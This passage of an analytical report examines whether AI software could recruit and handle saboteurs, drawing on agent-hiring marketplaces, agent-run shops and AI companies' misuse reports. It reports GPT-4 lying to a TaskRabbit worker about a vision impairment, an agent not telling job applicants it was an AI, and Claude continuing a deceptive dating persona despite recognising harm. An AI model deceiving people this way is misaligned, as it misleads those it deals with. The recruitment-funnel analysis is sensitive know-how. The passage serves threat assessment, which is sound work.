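The best time to interrupt such a request may be just before the person acts. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research on consumer decisions in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning. The software can deliver that warning in an experiment, but in a private chat it would have to come from the platform, a friend who happens to hear about the job, or the recruit's own doubts.

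## Handling of recruits after they agree

Once a recruit agrees, the handler assigns tasks, checks that the recruit has done them, pays, keeps the recruit calm and compliant, and eventually ends the relationship. This can go on for decades with a spy inside a ministry, but it may take only a few days with a disposable recruit, whose handler can do parts of it badly without losing much.

The east London fire shows how people have divided this work. A Telegram account called "Privet Bot" dealt with Dylan Earl. Earl enlisted Jake Reeves, who recruited the three men who carried out the attack, according to *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, published by the London barristers' chambers 6KBW. When OCCRP investigated a "Privet Bot" in 2024, nobody had tied that account to a specific attack. If Earl's contact was the same account, as the name and the Wagner connection suggest,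 the London case ties it to one.

Earl held up his passport in a picture to prove his identity to the account, CFJC Today reports. The site was a target because firms there often shipped goods to Ukraine, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). Earl and Reeves watched live video of the fire during the attack, according to UK Defence Journal. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a BBC report that the handlers then cut Earl's £9,000 fee because he had not waited for their final confirmation. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000, a little under half of that fee.

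Earl and Reeves found the men who lit the fire and watched them work, so the remote handler had little to do with them. United24 Media describes a similar arrangement in another network, where one middleman handed out graffiti, spying and arson jobs. A second vetted recruits, oversaw payments and dealt with the Russian handler, reportedly earning €10,000 in commission over two years. Software could replace the remote handler, the middlemen or both, but the middlemen would be harder to replace because they do most of the work.

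### Giving tasks to people

Handlers often begin with small tasks. According to Firstpost, Ukraine's security service says that Russian handlers test recruits' obedience and reliability with jobs such as photographing infrastructure or putting up leaflets. One young Ukrainian received $50 for photographing local government buildings, and a second handler contacted him weeks later.

In a 2023 safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4, the model persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers helped the model use the site, so the test showed that it could write a useful lie but not that it could hire someone unaided.

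There are now marketplaces where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. One of them, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026. An agent can post a task there through a software connection, without anyone filling in a web page. The customer specifies the task and the proof required, and releases payment after reviewing the proof. In December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles and said that a customer's AI agent could choose the worker.

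Most of RentAHuman's customers still seem to be human. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an audit by an MIT researcher, covers 779 listings collected on 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Labels attributed 676 of them to humans and 72 to an agent or bot. Nobody can verify those labels, and the 72 came from only 20 account names.

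An earlier study, Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), found that 99 of 303 listings in February had reached the site through software channels. This isn't a count of AI agents either, since a person can use those channels and a program can operate an ordinary browser. But one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, so at least the posting was probably automatic. The site still labelled the customer as human on all 99 listings, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what had hired them.

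Some of the tasks would suit a handler who wanted to hide the purpose of the work. One automated system posted seven listings for people to phone an institution, such as a public library, and report what they learned directly to software. Another account posted a request for someone to deliver a cold drink to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. A customer offered €9 for someone to walk in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, but Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it.

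The Porto job shows that a person will do something odd in public for very little money and without an explanation. However, the job was harmless, and there is no evidence that an AI agent ordered it. The listings also don't show that agents often get work done. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures for the number of places filled, but even the highest is only 295 out of 12,049, or 2.4 percent. Workers were plentiful, since the typical listing drew 29 applications. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who tried to find work there and earned nothing.

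A marketplace can screen for crude abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that caught 51 abusive listings, such as requests for fake accounts, and flagged only one harmless listing. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the test was easy. Such rules would miss a listing that asks for a photograph of a gate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that filters need to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. This would be difficult if the handler spread the steps across several accounts or sites, because no single company would see all of them.

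On this evidence, software can autonomously describe a simple job, advertise it and take applications. This finding does not extend to choosing a target, which depends on what the state wants to achieve and how much risk it will accept.

### Checking the work

A handler in another country cannot inspect the damage, so recruiters ask for visual proof. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* reports that a recruiter offered reporters thousands of dollars for arson, wanted video as proof, and complained that reliable people were harder to find than money. Slidstvo.Info describes messages, intercepted by Ukraine's security service, in which a handler rejected a recruit's video because the fire was too small.

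Legitimate customers have the same problem. YeckehZaare recorded what the listings required of workers, and the table shows four of these requirements. The "all listings" column includes 31 listings that the site labelled "other".

| Requirement | All listings | Labelled agent or bot | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
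| Repeated work or checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

Listings with an agent or bot label asked for physical work and photographs more often, as one would expect if the customers were software that can't do physical work itself. YeckehZaare treats the differences as unconfirmed because so few accounts posted those listings. The difference in requests for repeated work reversed when he removed one of the accounts. He also studied only what customers asked for, not what workers sent or whether it was genuine.

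A model that can interpret images could probably check whether a recruit's photograph or video shows what the handler asked for, and reject a video of a small fire as well as the handler in Ukraine did. It is much harder to establish that the recruit made the video where and when they claim. Recruits who want the money without the risk can send old footage or generate a fake. Recruiters have used similar deception, passing off accidental fires as sabotage in some of the "Privet Bot" adverts.

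A large fire may appear in the local news, but that confirms only the fire and not who lit it, so a recruit could claim credit for an accident. Photographing a quiet building may leave no independent trace. In London, the live video gave Earl and Reeves better evidence than a file sent afterwards would have, and Reeves had also recruited the men himself. An AI agent can watch live video too, but it has no acquaintances to vouch for a stranger.

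How much this matters depends on what the handler can afford to lose. If a handler pays for every claim that looks plausible, then

cost of each real act = payment per claim / share of paid claims that are genuine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each job pays $1,000 and only one paid claim in five is genuine. Each real act then costs $5,000, a trivial sum for a state. But the share of genuine claims is likely to fall once people learn that the system pays for fakes. At one in 100, each real act would cost $100,000, and the handler would no longer have a reliable idea of what had happened. A sponsor who tolerates a lot of fraud can therefore automate the checking, but one who needs to know whether a particular attack took place would want a person to review the evidence.

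### Paying, or refusing to pay

Software can easily send money, but it is less clear that an AI agent can keep refusing someone who wants more. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office. Andon Labs, a safety company, supplied workers whom the agent could pay by the hour to restock it. Anthropic reports that customers talked the agent into numerous discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube, and that it did not reliably learn from these mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often intervened.

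A recruit might exploit the same weakness by pleading for an advance or insisting that an unconvincing video was real. The problem has probably shrunk. In a second phase of the office shop, Anthropic used a newer model and gave it better tools for tracking customers and stock. Revenue rose and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The model and the tools changed together, so it is unclear which helped. Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

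A handler can also avoid the problem by never paying. Detector Media reports that Kyiv's police chief, Dmytro Shumeiko, said nobody who agreed to burn cars for Russian services received the promised money. The recruiter who wrote to the BBC's reporters promised payment within hours. Shumeiko and the recruiter both have a reason to influence what potential recruits believe, but Earl's account suggests that at least some handlers pay. A handler who doesn't pay saves money on that job but gives the recruit no reason to take another.

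### Directing staff over weeks and months

The closest lawful comparison to handling recruits is an experiment where an AI agent manages employees. Andon Labs has run at least two since the office shop. In San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a lease, and told it to open a profitable store. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona received $21,000 to run a café and sent the baristas instructions on Slack.

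Both agents were good at setting up their businesses. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff after phone interviews, some as short as five minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Mona advertised for staff, arranged electricity and internet, and obtained permits for outdoor seating, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Fortune (2026) describes an agent posting a barista job, screening the applicants, interviewing them by phone and making offers without human help.

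Day-to-day management went less well. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. About a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup costs. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the ordering mistakes on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. When records of earlier orders fell outside the window, Mona placed new orders without taking them into account.

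Luna had a similar problem with an employee. It wrote an attendance policy but failed to apply it when the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for its own rules and reconsider. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

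The store's own account makes its agent, Luna, sound more independent. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking its human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. This is compatible with the dismissal, because an agent can handle nearly all routine decisions and still need help with the few that matter most, which is roughly the supervised level.

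These failures are somewhat dated because Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released much stronger models. Researchers have also built longer and more systematic tests. *MerchantBench* (2026) has eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run an online shop for 365 simulated days and compares them with three people new to the trade. The people had problems with 12.5 percent of their orders, a reminder that human workers are often unreliable too. *StoreBench* (2026) uses a tougher comparison, with 11 people who reported e-commerce experience.

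*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests agents under the kind of memory limit that affected Mona. During its simulated year, old messages drop out of the model's working memory, and only the opening instructions are certain to remain. To do well, an agent must recover the lost information or manage without it. Tests like these measure how agents handle stock, prices and orders, so they are a better guide to keeping track of tasks and payments than to managing a frightened recruit.

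Long-term reliability matters less for disposable recruits than these experiments might suggest. Handling a spy who reports for ten years would be much harder for a model than handling one job, which may involve a few dozen messages over several days. That many messages easily fit in a model's context, and the operator can store the tasks and payments of many recruits in an ordinary database. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, models from 2024 and early 2025 could already sustain a conversation for that long.

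### Supplies, panic and arrest

Some handling requires delivering a physical object. In the 2024 parcel plot, somebody had to make the incendiary devices and get them to the people who posted them. Software can't do this itself, though it might pay another person to carry something, as someone tried to do with the Barcelona listing. Each extra person could make a mistake or call the police. This limit affects the most dangerous operations more than simple vandalism, which needs no such supply chain.

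Recruits also lose their nerve. The telephone fraudsters in Russia kept people going with constant calls and, in Vladimir Vaitzel's case, threats. Firstpost, citing Ukraine's security service, reports that Russian handlers sometimes use flattery, manipulation or blackmail to gain trust or a hold over a recruit, and then assign riskier jobs. A language model can produce reassurance or pressure at any hour, but none of the business experiments tested whether it could keep someone committed to a crime. Luna tolerated an employee's lateness for months, but this is weak evidence either way because the agent's instructions were to open a store and make a profit, and its operator would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision.

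Under SCSP's proposal for handling spies, software would give a source security advice and adjust payments to output. It would also watch for signs of stress and warn a human officer, who would handle much of the response. Involving an officer makes sense when the source is valuable, but a handler who has no further use for a frightened recruit can stop replying, and software can do that without an officer.

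Arrest is harder for software to deal with, because messages may keep coming from the recruit's account after the police have taken the phone, and the handler has to notice that something has changed. People fail at this too, but an agent with the susceptibility to impostors that Anthropic reported might be especially easy to deceive. It could keep instructing an investigator or reveal something about other recruits. An operator can limit the damage by giving the agent very little information, but the agent then has less to draw on when a recruit asks an awkward question.

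### Who approves an attack

SCSP wants an accountable person to have the final say over whether to recruit someone, what to ask of them, and any action that poses a serious risk to the source or to American security. One reason is that somebody should be held responsible if a source dies.

SCSP's third category covers risks to the state as well as to the source. A state that doesn't care what happens to its recruits can ignore the risks to them, but it still cares about the risks to itself. One of the 2024 parcels caught fire at Leipzig airport. If it had ignited in flight, it could have killed many people and provoked a much stronger response from European governments than Moscow may have wanted.

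Some evidence suggests that handlers and their superiors want control over individual attacks. If the report about Earl's fee is right, his handlers expected him to wait for permission and punished him when he did not, though they may also have wanted an excuse to pay less. LRT (2026) reports that a recruiter told an undercover journalist what kind of target interested his superiors and said he would send the preparatory footage to his boss. The "Privet Bot" recruiter was more casual and asked the supposed Valeri Ivanov to propose a target, although someone might still have vetoed it later.

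Approval would also take little of an officer's time. The IISS figures imply about 90 Russia-linked incidents in Europe in the year to September 2026, roughly one every four days. Even if the number rose tenfold, an officer would need to approve only two or three a day, while software handled the far larger number of conversations that led to no attack. A state could therefore have people decide on every attack and still automate most of the labour.

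The people along the chain may not want the same thing as the state. A middleman who earns commission on each job gains from approving more of them, and suffers little if one causes an international crisis. Some officials may also prefer not to know the details. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could set a machine's goal without telling it to cheat. An officer could similarly approve a general aim, such as disrupting aid to Ukraine, and leave the software to choose the sites. A human would still have made a decision, but nobody would have considered the particular building or who might be inside.

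A person's approval does not guarantee a good decision either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing whether supervisors notice deliberately planted errors, and whether they miss more of them as they tire or oversee more agents at once. An officer approving sabotage while in another country would see only the target, photographs and account of the recruit that the software passed on. If the recruit had faked the photographs, the officer might authorise an attack on the wrong building.

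## What states and criminals are known to do with AI so far

Experiments that show what software can do under test conditions don't establish how intelligence services and criminals use it, because a state can have a tool and ignore it, or use it and fail. No public report has yet documented a language model recruiting a saboteur. The nearest cases come from espionage, fraud and political influence. In most of them AI helped a person who made the decisions, but in a few the software talked to strangers by itself.

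### Fake consulting firms

On 10 June 2026, US authorities seized 13 web domains belonging to fake consulting firms. According to the Justice Department, the people behind them had been setting up such sites since November 2023 and advertising analyst and consultant jobs on ordinary hiring platforms to find current and former holders of security clearances. The recruiters paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed the writers for "insider" information. The department describes the recruiters as suspected Chinese agents, but they deny that any foreign government was involved.

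*FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the targets unwitting Americans. "Unwitting" probably means unaware of the sponsor more than unaware that the act is a crime, since a clearance holder pressed for confidential material has good reason to suspect that handing it over is illegal.

The public evidence suggests that AI played a very small part in this case. The affidavit behind the seizures lists AI-generated photographs among the conspirators' methods, along with aliases and stolen identities. The Justice Department does not claim that software wrote to the candidates, but this is only weak evidence that people typed every message, because an affidavit has to justify a seizure and needn't describe the whole operation. The case is evidence of AI use at the assisted level, during the spotting stage.

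Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, had gone further in a video that April. He warned that intelligence officers can use AI to automate conversations, and that it removes the language mistakes that used to give them away, according to Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026). That article is an AI-written summary and misspells his name. An account from the law firm Steptoe, *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, confirms his broader point that AI has changed how foreign services try to recruit insiders. Rozhavsky may have had secret cases in mind, but the summary reports only that officers can use AI this way and mentions no operation in which they had.

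OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy. They had the model draft emails offering paid consultations to American state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI could not tell whether they sent the emails or whether anyone replied.

One of these users also asked for help installing software that swaps faces during live video. The emails tried to move their recipients onto a video call quickly, so someone probably planned to appear on the call with a swapped face. If so, AI would have written the emails and disguised the caller, but a person would have done the talking.

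### An attempt to recruit informants in Syria

The fullest public account of AI in recruitment is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An operator working in Chinese used the company's model, Claude, to try to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, offering to pay them for reports on the units. Anthropic judges that the work served the Chinese government and, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor rather than a state officer.

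Claude contributed to almost every stage:

- Spotting: the operator used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned them into structured records in Chinese.
- Assessment: Claude profiled individuals, including their personal vulnerabilities, and scored how approachable they were.
- Development and the request: Claude planned an approach lasting several days, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to do next. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for mistakes.
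- Handling: Claude formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer.

A person ran the conversations throughout, so this was assisted recruitment. But the assistance was substantial. The operator did not speak Arabic and, without Claude, would have needed a translator who knew the dialect and probably a regional specialist. A Russian handler looking for recruits in Poland or Germany could save on staff in the same way.

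Anthropic does not report that anyone in Syria agreed, so the case shows that a state-aligned operator adopted the technology but not that it worked. The operator also wanted information rather than sabotage. An informant inside an armed unit has to stay in place and keep reporting, so recruiting one is much closer to the classic recruitment cycle than to hiring someone to set a fire.

### Software that talks to strangers alone

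Criminals have gone further than any known state in automating conversations with their targets. OpenAI's February report also covers a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media adverts for a fake dating service. Men who clicked on an advert met a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, and sent them on to Telegram. There, they received both automated replies and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. A human "mentor", also using ChatGPT, then pushed each victim through a series of tasks that cost more and more money.

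The scammers thus automated less as the stakes rose. Software alone handled the first contact, people and software shared the trust-building, and a person took the money with AI help. Trafficked scam workers had described much the same caution about the final step in interviews with researchers. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though it could not verify the scammers' own figures. It also thinks the targeted adverts were a key reason people responded.

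The escalating tasks resemble the way handlers test recruits with small jobs before offering bigger ones. The resemblance is limited because the victims were paying in the hope of meeting a woman, whereas a disposable recruit is paid to do something that could lead to prison.

A second case comes closer to autonomous development than any other known operation. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 characters running on Claude, which talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The average was at most about 94 messages per person, more than the few dozen that a one-off sabotage job might need.

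The studio still needed people, so it hired gig workers and mixed their profiles in with the artificial ones, at roughly one real person to every three characters. The workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which helped to convince sceptical users that the apps were genuine. When they texted, another company's model suggested three replies and they tapped one. A handler who works entirely by text, like the recruiter behind "Privet Bot", might never need anyone to appear on live video.

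This shows that software can hold thousands of friendly chats at once, outside a laboratory, with people who don't know what they are talking to. It is much weaker evidence about recruitment, because the users had joined a dating app to talk to strangers, and the studio wanted them only to make small payments for more messages, not to break the law.

### An agent that borrowed someone's identity

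Anthropic also found an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, in which an AI agent impersonated a real activist. An operator had the agent study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise AI was involved. The operation also used almost 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

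Impersonation avoids most of the work of development, because the contacts already trusted the man the agent was imitating. In the 2024 parcel plot, the former submariners' friendships provided that trust. Impersonation requires someone suitable to imitate, so it would not help a handler who advertises to strangers.

A committee approved the operation's content, but Anthropic does not make clear whether anyone approved individual chat messages, so the level of automation is uncertain. Anthropic's heading for the case mentions recruitment inside Iran, but the details concern profiling, impersonation and propaganda. The MEK is also not a state, although a state could copy the technique.

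### Profiling for Iran and China

Iranian handlers already recruit Israelis over Telegram. Anthropic describes an Iran-linked operator who started with an existing list of names and used Claude to run an automated tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and in Jewish organisations abroad. Such profiles could help a recruiter, but they could equally help someone who wanted to hack, intimidate or attack the people on the list, and Anthropic does not connect them to the recruitment on Telegram.

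Two other Iranian units used Claude mainly for surveillance at home. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used the model to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. This is evidence that Iranian security bodies have adopted language models for surveillance, but not that they use them for recruitment.

China's use looks more routine. One operation produced dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians, each with an entry for leverage officials might use against the person. Anthropic says a single office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. Gathering leverage is part of assessment in the classic recruitment cycle, though the office may have wanted it to pressure people rather than recruit them.

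### Getting other people to speak

A few influence operations came closer to the request stage by trying to get real people to do something. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who invented characters who were Chinese immigrants in America. They asked ChatGPT to write messages from these characters urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. If the YouTuber had agreed, he or she would have understood the task without knowing who sponsored it, like Miller when he built a cage on his truck for the Internet Research Agency.

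In another operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to ghost-write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. On the operator's instructions, neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience, and its account does not establish how much the two speakers knew.

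Both were assisted operations involving speech, which is lawful and has little downside for the speaker. They show that operators already use models to prepare requests to unwitting people, but these requests were of the mildest kind.

The table grades the main cases at each stage by the highest level that the evidence supports, so the true level may be higher.

| Case | Operator | Stages involving AI | Level |
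|---|---|---|---|
| Seized consultancy websites | Suspected Chinese agents | Spotting | Assisted |
| Consultancy emails | Probably in China | Spotting, first approach | Assisted |
| Informants in Syria | Aligned with the Chinese state | Spotting to request, some reporting | Assisted |
| Religious dossiers | Aligned with the Chinese state | Assessment | Supervised |
| Profiles of Israelis | Linked to Iran | Assessment | Supervised |
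| Impersonated activist | Aligned with the MEK | Assessment, development | Supervised, possibly autonomous |
| Indonesian romance scam | Criminals in Cambodia | Spotting to extraction of money | Autonomous at first contact, assisted at the end |
| Dating apps | Commercial studio in China | Development | Autonomous |

No case in the table involved software handling a recruit over a series of real-world tasks. The two operations in which software clearly conversed autonomously were run for money. In the only documented attempt at end-to-end recruitment, a person was in charge of every exchange.

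### Russia

Russia runs the largest known programme of disposable recruits, so it is the obvious place to look for automation. In *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, a late October 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Ahana Datta Fasel finds no evidence that Russia already uses autonomous agents to manage a coordinated campaign to manipulate how NATO responds. Fasel thinks the conditions for such a campaign are emerging.

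Her finding concerns a campaign designed to test NATO's limits. Such a campaign is much more ambitious than a chatbot that answers replies to a job advert, so its absence doesn't rule out the chatbot.

Fasel bases her argument about what may come next on two of Anthropic's cases. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI agents that detected when security software had caught the group's malware, rebuilt it and tried again. In the other, programmers in Russia used Claude to develop software for a drone swarm, though Anthropic considers them freelancers and not a state body. Fasel argues that an AI agent pursuing a goal set by a human could continuously probe for weak points in the same way, which would make sabotage cheaper to sustain.

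The malware case is a poor guide to recruitment. A program can test within minutes whether security software still detects a file, and it can try again with very little effort or expense. A recruiter trying a new approach on a stranger may wait days for an answer, may never learn why the person stopped replying, and risks a report to the police each time. This may help explain why AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report, while people still ran the recruitment attempt in Syria.

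There is better evidence that Russian groups are interested in AI. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* draws on the online communications of state-affiliated and state-aligned Russians, including affiliates of groups like Wagner. These Russians share practical knowledge of AI and look for people with technical skills. But they mostly discuss propaganda, and the study does not assess what senior intelligence officers are planning. The Russian operations in OpenAI's February report also produced articles and social media comments, and recruited nobody for sabotage.

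MI5 has not publicly linked the two subjects either. Its director general, Ken McCallum, gave his annual speech on 13 October, and Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarises the threats he covered. He spoke of Russia's use of criminal and volunteer intermediaries, according to Fasel. On AI, he discussed cyberattacks and terrorists who use it to improve their reconnaissance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK spy chief*.

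In late October, the Czech news site Novinky's *Ukrajinská rozvědka rekrutovala mladé Rusy přes seznamovacího chatbota, tvrdí FSB* reported the FSB's claim that Ukrainian intelligence had recruited young Russians through a dating "chatbot" on Telegram. The "chatbot" is the matchmaking service Leonardo Daivinchik. A Telegram bot need not contain a language model, and even on the FSB's account, people rather than software did the deceiving. *Recruited via Telegram* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, puts the number of users detained since July 2025 at 56, ten more than Meduza reported.

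### What models refuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a refusal rate for recruitment in these reports. In the individual cases, models tend to refuse requests that are plainly harmful and help with those that look like ordinary work.

Claude declined several of the Syria operator's most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale, but it still translated, drafted and advised for the operator. It refused the Iranian surveillance units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped build many of the tools. It refused nine of an Iranian malware developer's ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. OpenAI's models refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister and to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

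On the dating apps, Claude stayed in character rather than refusing in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those for a lawful companion app, and nothing within a conversation showed that users were being deceived or charged. In a few exchanges, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but continued.

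These results can't be turned into a general rate because they come from users the companies caught, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. In all but one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, the operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones. Anthropic says it is using the findings to improve its safeguards and train later models.

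A model's refusal does not necessarily stop an operation. The user who wanted to smear Japan's prime minister later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. OpenAI concluded from these reports that Chinese law enforcement had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

### What companies catch, and what they can't see

AI companies catch a good deal of misuse by monitoring their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the operators mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone in the year to March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. Neither number measures recruitment, but these cases show that monitoring can find organised misuse and that investigators sometimes recognise a purpose that no single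 message reveals.

A ban doesn't always keep an operator out. In May 2026, Anthropic banned an operator whose platform gave biology researchers covert access to Anthropic's models, and the operator was back within days. Companies share leads, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. But operators often use several companies' models for different parts of a job, as OpenAI noted in October 2025, so each company may see only part of it.

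Misuse of open-weight models is much harder to detect and stop, because the developer has no logs to search and no account to close. For example, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system writes its dossiers with a model on local computers. Anthropic's ban ended the design work, but the platform kept running.

Anthropic knows about that system only because its builder also used Claude. OpenAI learned of the Chinese police's local models only because somebody pasted the progress reports into ChatGPT. Neither company would find any trace of an intelligence service that ran an open-weight model and kept everything else off American services. The companies can still see some activity because some Chinese operators use American models despite a strategy that favours local ones. OpenAI says it can't determine why they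 do.

The police have a different source of evidence in the recruit's phone, which usually holds the handler's messages but not the software that produced them. Fluent German from a Russian handler might mean that a model ran the conversation, that a person used one to translate, or that the handler speaks German. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not tell the first two apart, because an order the model translated and one it wrote itself may read alike. Proof would normally have to come from an informant or the handler's computer, and the handler is usually in another country.

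The weight of the missing evidence therefore depends on how likely it was to surface. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a state already automates recruitment chats. If such a programme had an 80 percent chance of coming to light by now, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 17 percent. If the chance was only 20 percent, their estimate should fall only to 44 percent. An 80 percent chance may be reasonable for a large operation on a monitored American service, but even 20 percent looks too high for a small one on an open-weight model.

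## Whether automated recruitment would lead to more sabotage

Software that recruits people more cheaply won't necessarily cause more fires. The argument that it will depends on four premises:

1. Conversation is a scarce input to recruitment, so handlers would take on more people if talking to them took less work.
2. Language models can supply that conversation well enough.
3. More recruits mean more completed acts.
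4. Defenders cannot keep pace.

All four are plausible for a stranger who burns a parked car for cash, but much less so for an operation that needs explosives, travel or a particular target.

### Recruitment as a funnel

Salespeople use the word "funnel" for a process that loses people at every step. In recruitment, the number of completed acts is the number of people contacted multiplied by the success rate at each step:

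acts = contacts × share who reply × share of those who continue × share of those who accept × share of those who act

Suppose a handler contacts 10,000 people and 200 reply. Of those, 40 continue the conversation, four accept a job, and one carries it out. If one in every 1,000 people contacted reports the approach, the authorities also receive ten reports. These numbers are invented, and given the millions of suspicious adverts on Discord, the real yield may be far lower.

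The table shows what happens when something changes.

| Change | Contacts | People who accept | Acts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Staff can answer only 50 of the 200 replies | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Contacts double | 20,000 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Contacts double, but there are materials for only four recruits | 20,000 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| Better conversation doubles the share who accept | 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

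Automation helps most in the second row, where three quarters of the replies go unanswered. Software that answered every reply would quadruple the number of acts without any more adverts. When materials are the limit, doubling the contacts produces no additional acts and doubles the number of people who might go to the police.

Any report could expose the operation. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of leading the police to it in time, 10 reports would have a 40 percent chance of stopping it and 20 would have a 64 percent chance. A handler would therefore rather make the conversation more persuasive than contact more people, because either could double the acts of sabotage but contacting twice as many people would also double the reports.

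The table also assumes that the second 10,000 people are as promising as the first. They are probably less promising if the handler began with the most likely places to find recruits. If the overall reply rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, doubling the contacts would produce no extra acts.

### When conversation is scarce

Romance scammers do run short of time to talk. Gressel and colleagues found that workers in scam compounds screened people in the first few exchanges and dropped the unpromising ones, because building trust with each person took weeks. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* explains that attackers have false positives too, people who take up time and yield nothing. An approach is worth making only if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost. An implausible opening email can therefore help a scammer by putting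 off sceptics before they take up time.

If conversations cost less, it becomes worthwhile for handlers to approach people who are less likely to carry out an act of sabotage. If an act is worth $2,000 to a handler and each conversation costs $20 in staff time, the chance of success must be more than 1 percent. At 20 cents a conversation, it must be more than 1 in 10,000.

But a handler of saboteurs also runs the risk that the stranger is a police officer or will call one, and a model doesn't reduce that risk. If it costs the handler an average of $10 per approach, making conversation a hundred times cheaper would lower the chance of success needed to make an approach worthwhile only threefold, from 1.5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Handlers who can abandon an account and open another face less risk, so they gain more from cheaper conversation.

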